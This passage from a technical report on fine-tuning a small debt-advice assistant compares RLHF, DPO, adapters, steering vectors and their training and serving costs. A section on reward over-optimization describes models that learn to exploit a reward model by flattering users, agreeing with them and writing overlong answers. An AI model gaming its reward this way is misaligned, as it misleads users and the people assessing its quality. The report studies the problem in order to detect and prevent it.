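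The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the task and the size of the model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, with a program checking the answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, supervised training 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, GRPO did slightly worse than the other two. On a harder maths test, five methods, including GRPO, scored within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters. Li did not run reinforcement learning at 7 billion, so the study can't show whether GRPO's advantage lasts in a model as large as the charity's.

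### What recent small open models used

Recent small models combine cheaper methods instead of following InstructGPT's recipe. Hugging Face used anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO, for SmolLM3.

| Model | Training after the supervised stage | Published compute |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | anchored preference optimization | 221,000 GPU-hours for pre-training |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 225 GPU-hours for DPO, 3,777 for reinforcement learning |
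| Apertus 1.5 8B | reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, then DPO on its own new answers, then training towards a charter | up to 1,150 GPU-hours for DPO |

The SmolLM3 figure comes from Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, which reports 384 H100s running for 24 days. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B* describes the training method. None of these recipes lists PPO against a reward model of human preferences.

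Reinforcement learning is expensive even without a reward model. In the figures for Olmo 3 from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, it took 17 times as many GPU-hours as DPO, and the GPUs that generated answers accounted for 88% of the reinforcement learning hours. At $2.89 an hour, Runpod's lowest H100 price, the final runs alone would cost about $10,900 for reinforcement learning and $650 for DPO. This was still a small expense for Olmo's makers, since all the post-training specific to the instruct model used 1.8% as much compute as pre-training. A charity that downloads the model for free pays nothing for pre-training, so the same expense would be a much larger share of what it spends on the model.

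### Does alignment training still cost ability?

Training InstructGPT with PPO lowered its scores on reading comprehension, translation and other standard tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing pre-training text into the PPO updates recovered most of the loss, while a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model never recovered it fully. In early RLHF experiments at Anthropic (Bai et al., 2022), the loss occurred mainly in small models.

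Recent evidence is more encouraging. In Li's experiments, no method changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on three general benchmarks by more than 0.3 points. The training was short and only covered maths, so a longer run on conversations might do more damage. In the Llama 3 8B results above, PPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered reasoning by 1.6 points and coding by 0.5, but PPO with the larger reward model raised reasoning by 2.2.

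A well-trained small model is therefore no longer likely to have a large alignment tax, but a bad training run can still cause one.

### Reward over-optimization

A reward model only approximates what people want. As training continues, the actor learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and real quality stops improving or falls. This is called reward over-optimization. If the charity's reward model scored warmth slightly too highly, the assistant might first become kinder and then begin to flatter users and agree with them again.

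The reward keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Ivison and colleagues followed one PPO run for three passes over its prompts. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, rose throughout, but its ability to follow precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass and its maths score at the end of that pass. GPT-4 had also labelled the preference data, so it and the reward model probably tended to score the same kinds of answers highly. The charity should test with a different judge from the one that labelled its training data.

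Length and repetition are easier to spot. After PPO, models in *A Long Way to Go* that were trained on answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, tended to write without stopping. Santacroce and colleagues saw models repeat their answers on data from the same site. Readers there tend to vote for longer answers, so a reward model can predict their votes fairly well from length alone.

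A stronger penalty for drift slows over-optimization, but it also slows learning. Better reward models are a less reliable remedy. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on four times as much data, its score on a reward-model benchmark rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the score of the language model trained with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

The most dependable check is to have people read the answers. The charity could save the model ten times during a run and ask an adviser to rate 50 answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. At three minutes an answer, this takes 25 hours of the adviser's time. If the ratings fall while the reward rises, the charity should go back to the version with the best ratings and correct the preference data before training again.

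## Reinforcement learning that trains only adapters

When reinforcement learning changes only adapters, the four models in PPO can share one set of frozen weights. For the charity's model, this cuts memory from 288 GB to about 17 GB, which fits on one GPU. Training time and cost fall much less, because the model still has to write as many answers and the program still has to score them.

### Four models from one set of weights

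As in DPO with LoRA, switching off the actor's adapter recovers the reference model. Santacroce and colleagues also start the critic as a copy of the reward model, so switching off the critic's adapter recovers the reward model. Two sets of weights can then serve as all four models. This saved about 20% of the memory without hurting performance.

Their full method, Hydra-RLHF, needs only one set. The model has two output heads, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a score. A joint supervised stage trains both heads on preference pairs, with the loss

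L = L_answer + 0.1 · L_reward

The first term is the usual training error on the preferred answer, and the second is the reward model's loss. PPO then trains one adapter for the actor and another for the critic. With both adapters off, a single pass through the model gives the reference probabilities and the reward.

The charity could skip the joint stage by training its reward model as a third adapter on the same weights. Once trained, this adapter stays frozen and takes up only 84 MB. The critic's adapter can start as a copy of it.

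The table gives the memory for the charity's model with rank-16 adapters, before activations and the key-value cache.

| Arrangement for PPO | Memory |
|---|---|
| Every weight trained, four separate models | 288 GB |
| Adapters, four copies of the weights | 65 GB |
| Adapters, two copies | 33 GB |
| Adapters, one copy | 17.4 GB |
| Adapters, one copy stored in 4 bits | about 7.4 GB |

### What Hydra-RLHF measured

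Santacroce and colleagues tested these arrangements in 2023 on Llama 7B, with sequences of 800 tokens and rank-128 adapters. The table shows memory per 80 GB A100.

| Method | Answers at a time | Models | Activations | Total | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | – |
| PPO with adapters, four copies | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
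| Hydra-PPO, one shared adapter | 4 | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |
| Hydra-PPO, two adapters | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |

Hydra-PPO was almost three times as fast because sharing the weights left room to process four answers at a time instead of one.

The first row is an estimate. Full PPO didn't fit on the team's GPUs, so they ran it on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and scaled the result up. According to their appendix, the scaling factor came from runs with adapters.

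The estimate of 111.8 GB for the models in full PPO is probably about a fifth too high. The team split the optimizer's data across eight GPUs, so each trained weight takes 2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes per GPU instead of 16, and the four models together take about 94 GB per GPU in the units of the table. The same calculation gives 53.5, 14.2 and 15.8 GB for the three set-ups that the team measured, all within 1% of the real figures. The sum used for the charity gives 36 bytes per parameter for the four models, or 243 GB for the 6.7 billion parameters of Llama 7B, because it does not split the optimizer's data.

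The activation estimate is harder to believe. Adapters do little to reduce activation memory, yet the estimate for full PPO is eight times what was measured with adapters for the same number of answers. 220 GB is therefore not a reliable figure for the memory full PPO needs.

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those from the others. The next table gives each method's average win rate, counting a tie as half a win, on four datasets for Llama and two for OPT.

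| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| The same, then PPO with adapters | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Joint supervised and reward training | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| The same, then Hydra-PPO with one shared adapter | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| The same, then Hydra-PPO with two adapters | 55.5% | 52.3% |

Hydra-PPO with two adapters did best on Llama but not on OPT, the smaller model. The joint stage seems to be the problem, because it left OPT almost 6 points behind ordinary supervised training. PPO then added about 9 points, slightly more than it added after ordinary supervised training. A developer with a very small model may therefore do better with a separate reward adapter. Using one adapter for both the actor and the critic saves little memory and made training highly unstable.

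None of these comparisons includes full PPO, so they can't show whether adapters match it.

### Google's comparison with full training

A Google team made that comparison in 2024 in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper covers six datasets, with tasks that include summarising posts and messages, giving harmless and helpful answers, operating a phone and answering questions about images. The team used REINFORCE with a separate model to estimate rewards, and put adapters only on the attention matrices. These adapters held less than 0.1% of the weights in the large text models.

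| Stage | Peak memory compared with full training | Speed compared with full training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model | 43–74% | 1.15 to 1.9 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 73–80% | 1.05 to 1.3 times |

Adapters save less time in the second stage because they speed up only the updates. Writing and scoring the answers takes as long as before. The memory saving is also much smaller than the charity calculated, probably because the team kept separate copies of the frozen models.

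The team concludes that adapters perform as well as full training, and this holds for PaLM 2 S, the largest of its three text models. On Reddit summaries, for example, a judge model preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline 86.5% of the time with rank-16 adapters and 87% with full training. The results were less even on the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS.

| Task, smallest model | Supervised only | Full training | Rank-16 adapters |
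|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 66.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Helpful answers, win rate | – | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Reddit summaries, win rate | 16.0% | 48.4% | 31.7% |
| Message summaries, win rate | 14.1% | 33.7% | 31.7% |
| Phone actions judged correct | 24.3% | 11.7% | 14.6% |

The paper describes the adapters as marginally worse at this size. That is fair for most tasks, but on Reddit summaries the adapters achieved less than half the improvement of full training. On the phone task, both kinds of reinforcement learning made the model worse.

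Adapter placement may explain part of the Reddit gap, since Thinking Machines Lab later found that attention-only adapters also underperform in reinforcement learning, at least on maths. The gap was specific to the smallest model. The middle model did slightly better on Reddit summaries with adapters (79.5%) than with full training (77.7%). Google has not published the models' sizes, so the charity can't tell which one is closest to its own.

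### One bit per answer

The reinforcement learning experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* gave a stronger result. Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, with a reward for correct answers. Adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, even at rank 1. They also worked over a wider range of learning rates than full training, and their best rate was again about ten times as high. The Lab repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set of problems. With the best learning rate for each setup, the model improved almost identically with full training and with adapters of different ranks. With either method, it also learned to backtrack and check its own work.

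The Lab had expected this because of how little each answer teaches the model. In a simple policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE, the update from one answer is

G = S · A

where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and A is its advantage. S shows how to make this answer more likely, and the program can compute it without knowing the reward. Everything the update reveals about which answers earn rewards must therefore come through the single number A. If A can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. For an answer that is simply right or wrong, that is about one bit, however long the answer is.

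One of the Lab's runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At about one bit of reward information per answer, that gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. At the estimated 2 bits per weight, it could store almost 20 times as much information as the run could provide. Supervised training provides far more information, about one bit per token, so a 300-token example answer can provide as much information as 300 of these rewards.

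### Does this apply to human preferences?

A reward model scores answers on a continuous scale instead of marking them right or wrong, so each score can carry more than one bit. But even if the charity's reward model could reliably distinguish 1,000 levels of quality, each score would carry only about 10 bits. The scores for the 80,000 answers in the charity's planned run would then total about 800,000 bits, or about 1% of the capacity of its rank-16 adapter.

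PPO complicates the count by giving each token its own advantage. But the differences between tokens' advantages come from the drift penalty and the critic, and the critic learns about preferences only from the same scores, so the bound should still be roughly right. Training the reward model takes even less capacity, because each preference label carries at most one bit, and the labels on the charity's 10,000 pairs carry at most 10,000 bits in total.

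The Lab tested only maths problems with checkable answers, but Google's experiments used learned rewards. On PaLM 2 S, reward models with rank-1 adapters were nearly as accurate as those with higher ranks. In the reinforcement learning stage, rank 1 was slightly better than rank 16 on harmlessness but 1.5 to 8.7 points worse on the other four text tasks. Evidently, enough capacity doesn't guarantee equal results, because an adapter must also be able to make the right kind of change to the weights, and training must find that change. Rank 16 adds so little memory that the charity has no reason to risk rank 1.

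A small adapter also doesn't protect against a bad reward model, because rules such as "longer answers score higher" and "agree with the user" take very few bits to learn.

### Later tests on reasoning

*Tina* (Wang et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about $9. The best version solved 13 of the 30 problems (43%) in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But that is a small test, and the starting model had already learned to reason from a much larger model's answers. The $9 is also the cost of reproducing the best version, not of all the experiments that led to it.

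*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared more than 12 kinds of adapter on maths with checkable rewards. It found that rank-1 adapters severely limited reasoning, which conflicts with the Lab's result. Some newer versions of LoRA also beat standard LoRA, unlike most of those that He and colleagues tested. This gives the charity another reason to choose a moderate rank, but these maths results don't show that it needs a newer version of LoRA for conversations.

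Adapters did slightly worse than full training in *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which replaces one reward per answer with one per token. The model attempts a problem, is told whether it succeeded and writes a few notes on what went wrong. It then writes new answers without the notes, and the same model, with the notes in its prompt, scores every token of those answers. This is close to the context distillation described earlier.

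| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 73.3% | 81.2% | 64 GB |
| Adapters, rank 128 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 22 GB |
| Adapters, rank 64 | 70.0% | 79.4% | 18 GB |

Rank might matter more here partly because the run may have involved more bits. Its 128,000 answers would contain 128 million bits if they averaged 1,000 tokens and each token carried one bit. That is 400 times as many as in the Lab's maths run. Even so, the rank-128 adapter lost only 1.1 to 1.6 points.

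The memory figures are less reliable. The main text says the rank-128 adapter uses 34% of the memory of full training, which agrees with 22 GB out of 64, but a figure caption reports a reduction of 72–73%, which fits only rank 64. The 64 GB for full training is also half of the 128 GB expected at 16 bytes per parameter, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Its count of trained weights is too low as well. It lists 104 million for rank-128 adapters on all attention and feed-forward layers, but on a model of the charity's shape they would have about 336 million. The accuracy results may still be sound, but the charity shouldn't plan its hardware around these numbers.

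### When the reward comes from a judge with a checklist

The most relevant recent test for the charity is *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with no single correct answer for a program to check. For each question, a judge model rated the answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The charity could use the same method with a rubric that requires the correct debt rule and forbids opening with agreement. It would then need no preference pairs or reward model.

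The team trained the model with GRPO under three rewards, updating either all its weights or only rank-32 adapters. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100 and come from 1,000 questions in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The untrained model scored 26.6.

| Judge during training | Every weight | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, ignoring answers on which they strongly disagreed | 33.0 | 29.5 |

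Adapters matched full training with the first judge but scored 3.5 points lower with the best of the three rewards. Each adapter score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The team suspects that the adapters ran out of capacity, but this is unlikely because the ratings contained so little information. The run used only 6,400 answers, each rated with the average of two scores from 1 to 10. That average can take 19 values, or about 4 bits, so the whole run provided around 27,000 bits to an adapter with tens of millions of weights.

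The learning rate is a more likely cause. All the runs used 5 × 10⁻⁶, without the tenfold increase that adapters usually need, and lasted only 100 steps. Adapters that had barely begun to learn would score similarly whatever the reward, as these did. Repeating the runs with a higher rate would test this explanation.

On the full benchmark, which allowed longer answers, GPT-4o-mini produced the best model of the five judges tested alone, so it was not simply the weakest judge. The 1,000-question test cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, and 43% of the answers from the model trained fully with GPT-4o-mini hit a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with only 1.4% with adapters. Adapters therefore seem to slow the growth in answer length, but a length penalty worked better. Full training with the penalty scored 31.4 and kept answers almost as short as adapters did.

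The choice of judge matters for a charity that wants fewer agreeable mistakes. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model as judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the cases where the two strongly disagreed. One rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The model's answer was that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Before training, the charity should have its judge rate some fluent answers that break an essential rule.

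### Adapters and drift from the original model

Adapters may also keep a model closer to its original behaviour. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems, using one 32 GB GPU. Drift from the original model grew with the adapter's rank. On Gemma 3 1B, removing the penalty for drift made the reward fall from 3.0 to zero when all the weights were trained. With rank-16 adapters, the reward stayed just below 4 with or without the penalty.

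Removing the penalty saved an average of 7 to 20 minutes per run, or 5–11% of the time, because the program no longer had to run the reference model. The runs had only 300 steps and one random seed each. Adapters and full training both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so part of the apparent stability may come from adapters learning more slowly at that rate.

The charity should still keep the penalty as a brake on reward over-optimization, since the reference model takes no extra memory.

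### The cost of an adapter-only run

The estimate below uses the same 80,000 answers and A100 prices as the one for full PPO. Updates run at 25% of the GPU's rated speed, as assumed for LoRA earlier, and don't need gradient checkpointing because the activations fit in an 80 GB GPU's memory.

| Method | Memory for the models | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 288 GB | 54 | $114 |
| PPO with adapters | 17.4 GB | 44 | $92 |
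| Full GRPO | 160 GB | 33 | $69 |
| GRPO with adapters | 16.8 GB | 28 | $59 |

Training only adapters reduces the memory PPO needs by 94% but the cost by only about a fifth. The calculated speed-up of 1.23 times is within the range Google measured. The adapter run takes 44 hours on one GPU, compared with about 14 hours on four for full PPO. At the speed Santacroce and colleagues measured for Hydra-PPO, the adapter run would take 144 GPU-hours and cost $300.

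Training the reward adapter on 10,000 pairs would add about $6. If the charity used a rubric instead, GPT-4o-mini could rate all 80,000 answers for about $12, based on the $0.99 that Liu, Harrington and colleagues paid for 6,400. Eight runs of PPO with adapters would cost about $740 in GPU time. The engineering would probably take slightly less than the four weeks assumed for full PPO, because everything runs on one GPU, but the engineer would still have to watch for unstable training and reward over-optimization.

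In these runs, the charity can keep the rank and layers it chose for supervised training and try learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. The two studies above used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and this range includes ten times that rate.

PPO with adapters could barely fit on the charity's 24 GB card if PPO generated about 16 answers at a time. But fast generation programs often load their own copy of the weights, which would take another 16 GB. The card is also two to four times slower than an A100, so one run would take the assistant offline for roughly four to seven days.

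## Cost and delay per request after deployment

The charity pays for training once, but a prompt, a steering vector or a separate adapter adds computation to each of its 300,000 monthly requests, so even small additions accumulate.

### Reading the input and generating the answer

Arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads the input, which determines how long the user waits for the first word. Memory speed limits how fast the rest appears, as in RLHF, because generating each token requires fetching all 16 GB of weights.

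Suppose the charity's card does arithmetic at half the speed of an A100 and reads 1,000 GB a second from memory, which is typical of fast 24 GB cards. It would process about 2,400 input tokens a second, so a 600-token message would take 0.25 seconds. Each generated token would take at least 16 ms, so a 300-token answer would take at least 4.8 seconds.

Requests arrive every 8.6 seconds on average, so outside busy periods the card usually handles one or none at a time. Most published speed tests also use one request at a time (a batch size of 1), so their results are useful for the charity but are a poor guide to a busier service.

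### How much memory each token takes

The key-value cache stores one key and one value for each token, in every layer and every key-value head. For the charity's model, each token takes

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

or 128 KiB. A 400-token prompt takes 52 MB. The figure would be four times as large if each of the model's 32 query heads had its own keys and values, but groups of four share them.

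The weights take 16 GB of the 24 GB card. If software and temporary data take another 1 GB, the remaining 7 GB holds about 53,000 tokens. A finished request has 1,300 tokens, including the 400-token prompt, so 41 requests fit at once. Without the prompt, 59 would fit, and with a 4,000-token prompt, only 10 would. Even 10 is far above the charity's average load, so the charity has little reason to shorten the prompt to save memory.

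### When training costs less than a prompt

Processing a prompt token takes about 16 billion operations. Adding 400 tokens to each of 300,000 monthly requests therefore takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a month, six times as many as a LoRA training run on 10 million tokens. After 50,000 requests, or five days, an adapter that made those extra tokens unnecessary would have saved as much compute as its training used.

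The result depends heavily on traffic and prompt length. The table uses the earlier price of $2.09 an hour for an A100 and assumes the server processes the full prompt for every request.

| Requests a month | Prompt length | Monthly reading, in LoRA runs | Monthly cost | Time to equal one LoRA run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 400 tokens | 6 | $14 | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 400 tokens | 0.06 | $0.14 | 17 months |
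| 300,000 | 4,000 tokens | 60 | $143 | 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 4,000 tokens | 0.6 | $1.43 | 7 weeks |

A sweep of eight runs takes eight times as long to pay off, which is 40 days in the first row and 11 years in the second. Data can cost more than the training runs. If people write the 1,000 training examples for a total of $500 to $1,000, saving $14 a month takes three to six years to recover that cost.

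Removing the prompt may not actually save the $14. An A100 rented around the clock costs about $1,500 a month whether it is busy or idle, and processing the prompt takes up only 7 of the month's 720 hours. Removing the prompt lowers the bill only if the charity would otherwise need a second GPU to handle the load.

### Prefix caching

Prefix caching avoids most of the computation needed to process each request's input. The server processes the system prompt once, keeps its keys and values in memory, and reuses them for every request. This works because each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the prompt's keys and values don't depend on what the user writes after it.

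The new tokens still have to attend to the prompt. For each one, the model compares a query with 400 keys and adds up 400 values, across 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each:

4 × 4,096 × 400 × 32 = 210 million operations

Over the 900 user and answer tokens in a request, this adds up to about 3% of the compute needed to read the prompt. The prompt therefore takes almost six months, instead of five days, to use as much compute as one LoRA run. A 4,000-token prompt takes 17 days instead of 12 hours.

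The requests can also share a single copy of the prompt in memory. Even with a 4,000-token prompt, 54 requests then fit on the charity's card instead of 10.

The shared text must come first and be identical in every request. If the charity puts the date or the user's name at the top, the server has to process everything after it again, so such details belong at the end of the system prompt. In a longer conversation, the server can reuse the earlier turns in the same way.

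### Wu's estimate for short prompts

Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, argues that steering researchers should stop assuming their methods use much less compute or memory than prompting. Wu estimates that a prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 0.06% to compute or cache memory once the context passes 4,000 tokens, and less than 0.01% at 16,000.

His compute figures are inconsistent. The next table compares them for a context of 16,384 tokens and adds a calculation for the charity's model.

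| Extra compute per generated token | 50-token prompt | 400-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's text | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Wu's table | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| Wu's formula with his own numbers | 0.014% | 0.11% |
| The charity's model | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The formula's result is too low because it uses keys and values of only 64 numbers per layer, the size of one small attention head, while the charity's model has 32 query heads of size 128. In the charity's much shorter conversations, a 400-token prompt adds about 1.3% per generated token. The memory estimate is also too low, since 400 tokens take up 2.4% of a 16,384-token cache on any model of this type.

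A larger problem is that Wu leaves out the initial processing of the prompt. Without prefix caching, the charity's model processes 1,300 tokens per request instead of 900, or 44% more. Even with the corrected numbers, his conclusion that short prompts are cheap is right for a server with prefix caching, but it is wrong for short requests on a server without it.

### Measured delays for steering

Adding a fixed vector at one layer takes a few thousand additions per token, which is negligible compared with the 16 billion operations the model already performs. But the software that inserts the vector can take longer to run than the additions.

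Herbster and colleagues timed their three methods on Llama 3.3 70B with four H100s. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used an A100 to compare fixed vectors with its own method, FLAS, which computes a new change for every token. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering* (COAST; Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered a robot-control model on a B200. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) built steering into vLLM, a widely used serving program, and tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000.

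| Test | Batch size | Without steering | With steering | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues, three methods | 1 | 60.9 ms per token | 60.6–61.3 ms | none detectable |
| Jin and colleagues, fixed vector, Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 57.2 ms per token | 57.0 ms | none detectable |
| Jin and colleagues, FLAS, Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 57.2 ms per token | 79.5 ms | 39% |
| Miao and colleagues, three methods | 1 | 127 ms per call | 157–159 ms | 24–25% |
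| Xu, Mei and colleagues, one layer | 1 | 14.7 ms per token | 16.5–17.1 ms | 12–16% |
| Xu, Mei and colleagues, one layer | many | 7,563–10,248 tokens a second | 7,244–9,194 | 4–11% |

Miao and colleagues attribute the delay to PyTorch hooks. Their method multiplies by a large matrix, yet it took no longer than adding a plain vector. The hook ran ten times per call, so each run added about 3 ms.

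The two tests that found no slowdown used fairly slow set-ups. An A100's memory is fast enough for a 9-billion-parameter model to generate a token in about 9 ms, rather than 57 ms. Serving programs such as vLLM get closer to this limit partly by recording the sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it, and a hook can prevent the replay. The charity's delay is therefore likely to be closer to the roughly 2 ms per token that *EasySteer* reports, unless it stores the vector in the model file as a bias, as described earlier.

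Hooks that record activations add far more delay. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), copying every layer's activations out of vLLM made the first token take 10 to 15 times as long, even at one request a second. The charity needs to record activations only while it builds the vector, and should turn recording off before deployment.

Computing a new vector can cancel the time saved by a shorter prompt. FLAS runs an extra block, similar to a model layer, three times for each token. On Gemma 2 9B, this would add 6.7 seconds to a 300-token answer. Jin and colleagues expect better software to cut the overhead from 39% to about 20%. HyperSteer, another method in their test, computes only one vector per request. Processing the input took 3.2 times as long, but generation was no slower.

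In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that look up past experience for each task. Putting the experience in the prompt as text raised the reading time from 63 to 280 ms. A steering vector kept it at 71 ms, but computing the vector and its strength took another 208 ms, so the totals were almost equal. The charity avoids this extra delay because it uses the same vector for every request.

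Steering software can also interfere with the key-value cache. A vector changes the keys and values in all later layers, so steered and unsteered requests can't share a cached prompt. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when vLLM recomputed part of its cache, it left out the steering applied through hooks. A developer would see a weaker effect but no error. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in that sets the vector, layers and strength for each request, makes it easy to compare steered and unsteered answers on the live server.

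### Merged and separate adapters

Merging a LoRA adapter into the model, full fine-tuning and full RLHF all leave the model's speed unchanged. Each version needs its own 16 GB copy, so the charity's card can't hold two.

With separate adapters, one server can use a different adapter for each request. The charity might keep one for general advice and another for drafting letters. Each rank-16 adapter takes 84 MB, as much memory as 640 tokens of key-value cache.

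The charity's adapter adds only about 0.5% to the arithmetic, but much more to the delay. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) measured one rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B in a recent version of vLLM, with one request at a time on part of a Blackwell GPU.

| Storage of the original weights | Extra delay from one adapter |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16% |
| 8 bits | 26% |
| 4 bits | 43% |

As in training, the delay comes mainly from starting the adapter's two small multiplications. On an H100, the pair took about 13 microseconds, although fetching the adapter's weights took only about one. Storing the weights in fewer bits speeds up the large multiplications but not the small ones, so the adapter takes a growing share of the time. Tran and Yu overlap the large and small multiplications. For models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on H100-class GPUs, their software cut the time per token by 12–24% compared with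 vLLM's fastest settings. On an L40S GPU, it only matched those settings.

Merging an adapter into the original weights avoids the delay but can damage the adapter if those weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits. The merged weights must be rounded to the values that format allows, which erases any change smaller than half the gap between neighboring values. The charity serves its model in 16 bits, so it should merge into the 16-bit weights and then repeat its tests.

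Claimed speedups from software that serves many adapters are hard to compare because the baselines differ. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 62 systems, 27 of which used "vLLM" as a baseline. That name covered at least five different set-ups, including separate adapters, merged adapters and the bare model with no adapter. Reported gains ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times. A developer choosing a server is therefore better off timing it with their own adapters.

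Separate adapters also limit prefix caching, because the cache computed for a prompt under one adapter is generally not valid under another. Activated LoRA avoids this by applying the adapter only from a chosen point in the text, so the tokens before it keep the original model's keys and values. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) applies it to pipelines in which the original model answers and adapters then check the answer. The charity could check answers this way, but the user would have to wait for the check.

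### Estimated delays for the debt-advice assistant

The next table applies these figures to one request on the charity's GPU. The request takes about 5 seconds with no prompt, vector or adapter. The delays for steering and separate adapters are rough because they come from other GPUs.

| Method | Extra wait for the first token | Extra time to generate the answer | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
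| 400-token prompt, no caching | 0.16 s | 0.02 s | 52 MB per request |
| 400-token prompt, cached | almost none | 0.02 s | 52 MB in total |
| 4,000-token prompt, no caching | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | 524 MB per request |
| 4,000-token prompt, cached | almost none | 0.2 s | 524 MB in total |
| Steering vector inside vLLM | almost none | 0.5–0.7 s | 8 KB |
| Steering vector stored as a bias | none | almost none | 8 KB |
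| Separate adapter | small | 0.8 s | 84 MB |
| Merged adapter or fully trained model | none | none | 16 GB for each extra version |

A short cached prompt is thus faster than a separate adapter or a vector added by the serving software. Only the 1.6-second delay for a long prompt without caching might be large enough to determine the charity's choice.

### Phones and other edge devices

Long prompts cause longer delays on a phone than on a GPU because a phone does arithmetic much more slowly. If a phone performs a trillion useful operations a second, a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 seconds to process a 400-token prompt and 12 seconds to process a 4,000-token prompt. An app can avoid most of this wait by saving the prompt's keys and values in a file and loading them when it starts.

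Many phones also lack the memory for the charity's model, which takes about 6 GB in 4 bits, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes a little over 1 GB. Because phone models usually use 4-bit weights, a developer has to either keep the adapter separate, which adds delay, or merge it, which adds rounding errors. Merging in 16 bits and then compressing the result is simple, but the compressed model needs its own tests.

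Separate adapters make updates easier because the app can download tens of megabytes instead of the whole model. They also let one device switch between tasks. EdgeLoRA, one of the systems in Kliukovkin's study, builds on llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers and phones. EdgeLoRA's main experiment used 50 adapters and its largest used 1,000. An app with only one adapter doesn't need a system like this.

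## Experiments that compare the methods on the same model

Most of the results so far come from studies of one or two methods, each with its own model, data and grader. Experiments that apply several methods to one model make it easier to tell which works best. Their results don't all agree, mainly because the target behaviours and the effort spent on each method differ between experiments.

### Adding a concept to an answer

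In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B work a given concept into their answers. For each of two layers in each model, they sampled 500 concepts, ranging from rental services to programming errors. Each concept had 144 training examples, made up of 72 answers by GPT-4o-mini that contained the concept and 72 ordinary answers from Gemma.

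For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept, and this instruction went before the user's request. LoRA and full fine-tuning used the 72 answers that contained the concept as training data. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers, and it was added to the model's activations at one layer.

GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (c), relating to the request (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

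S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other qualities scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any quality makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the request.

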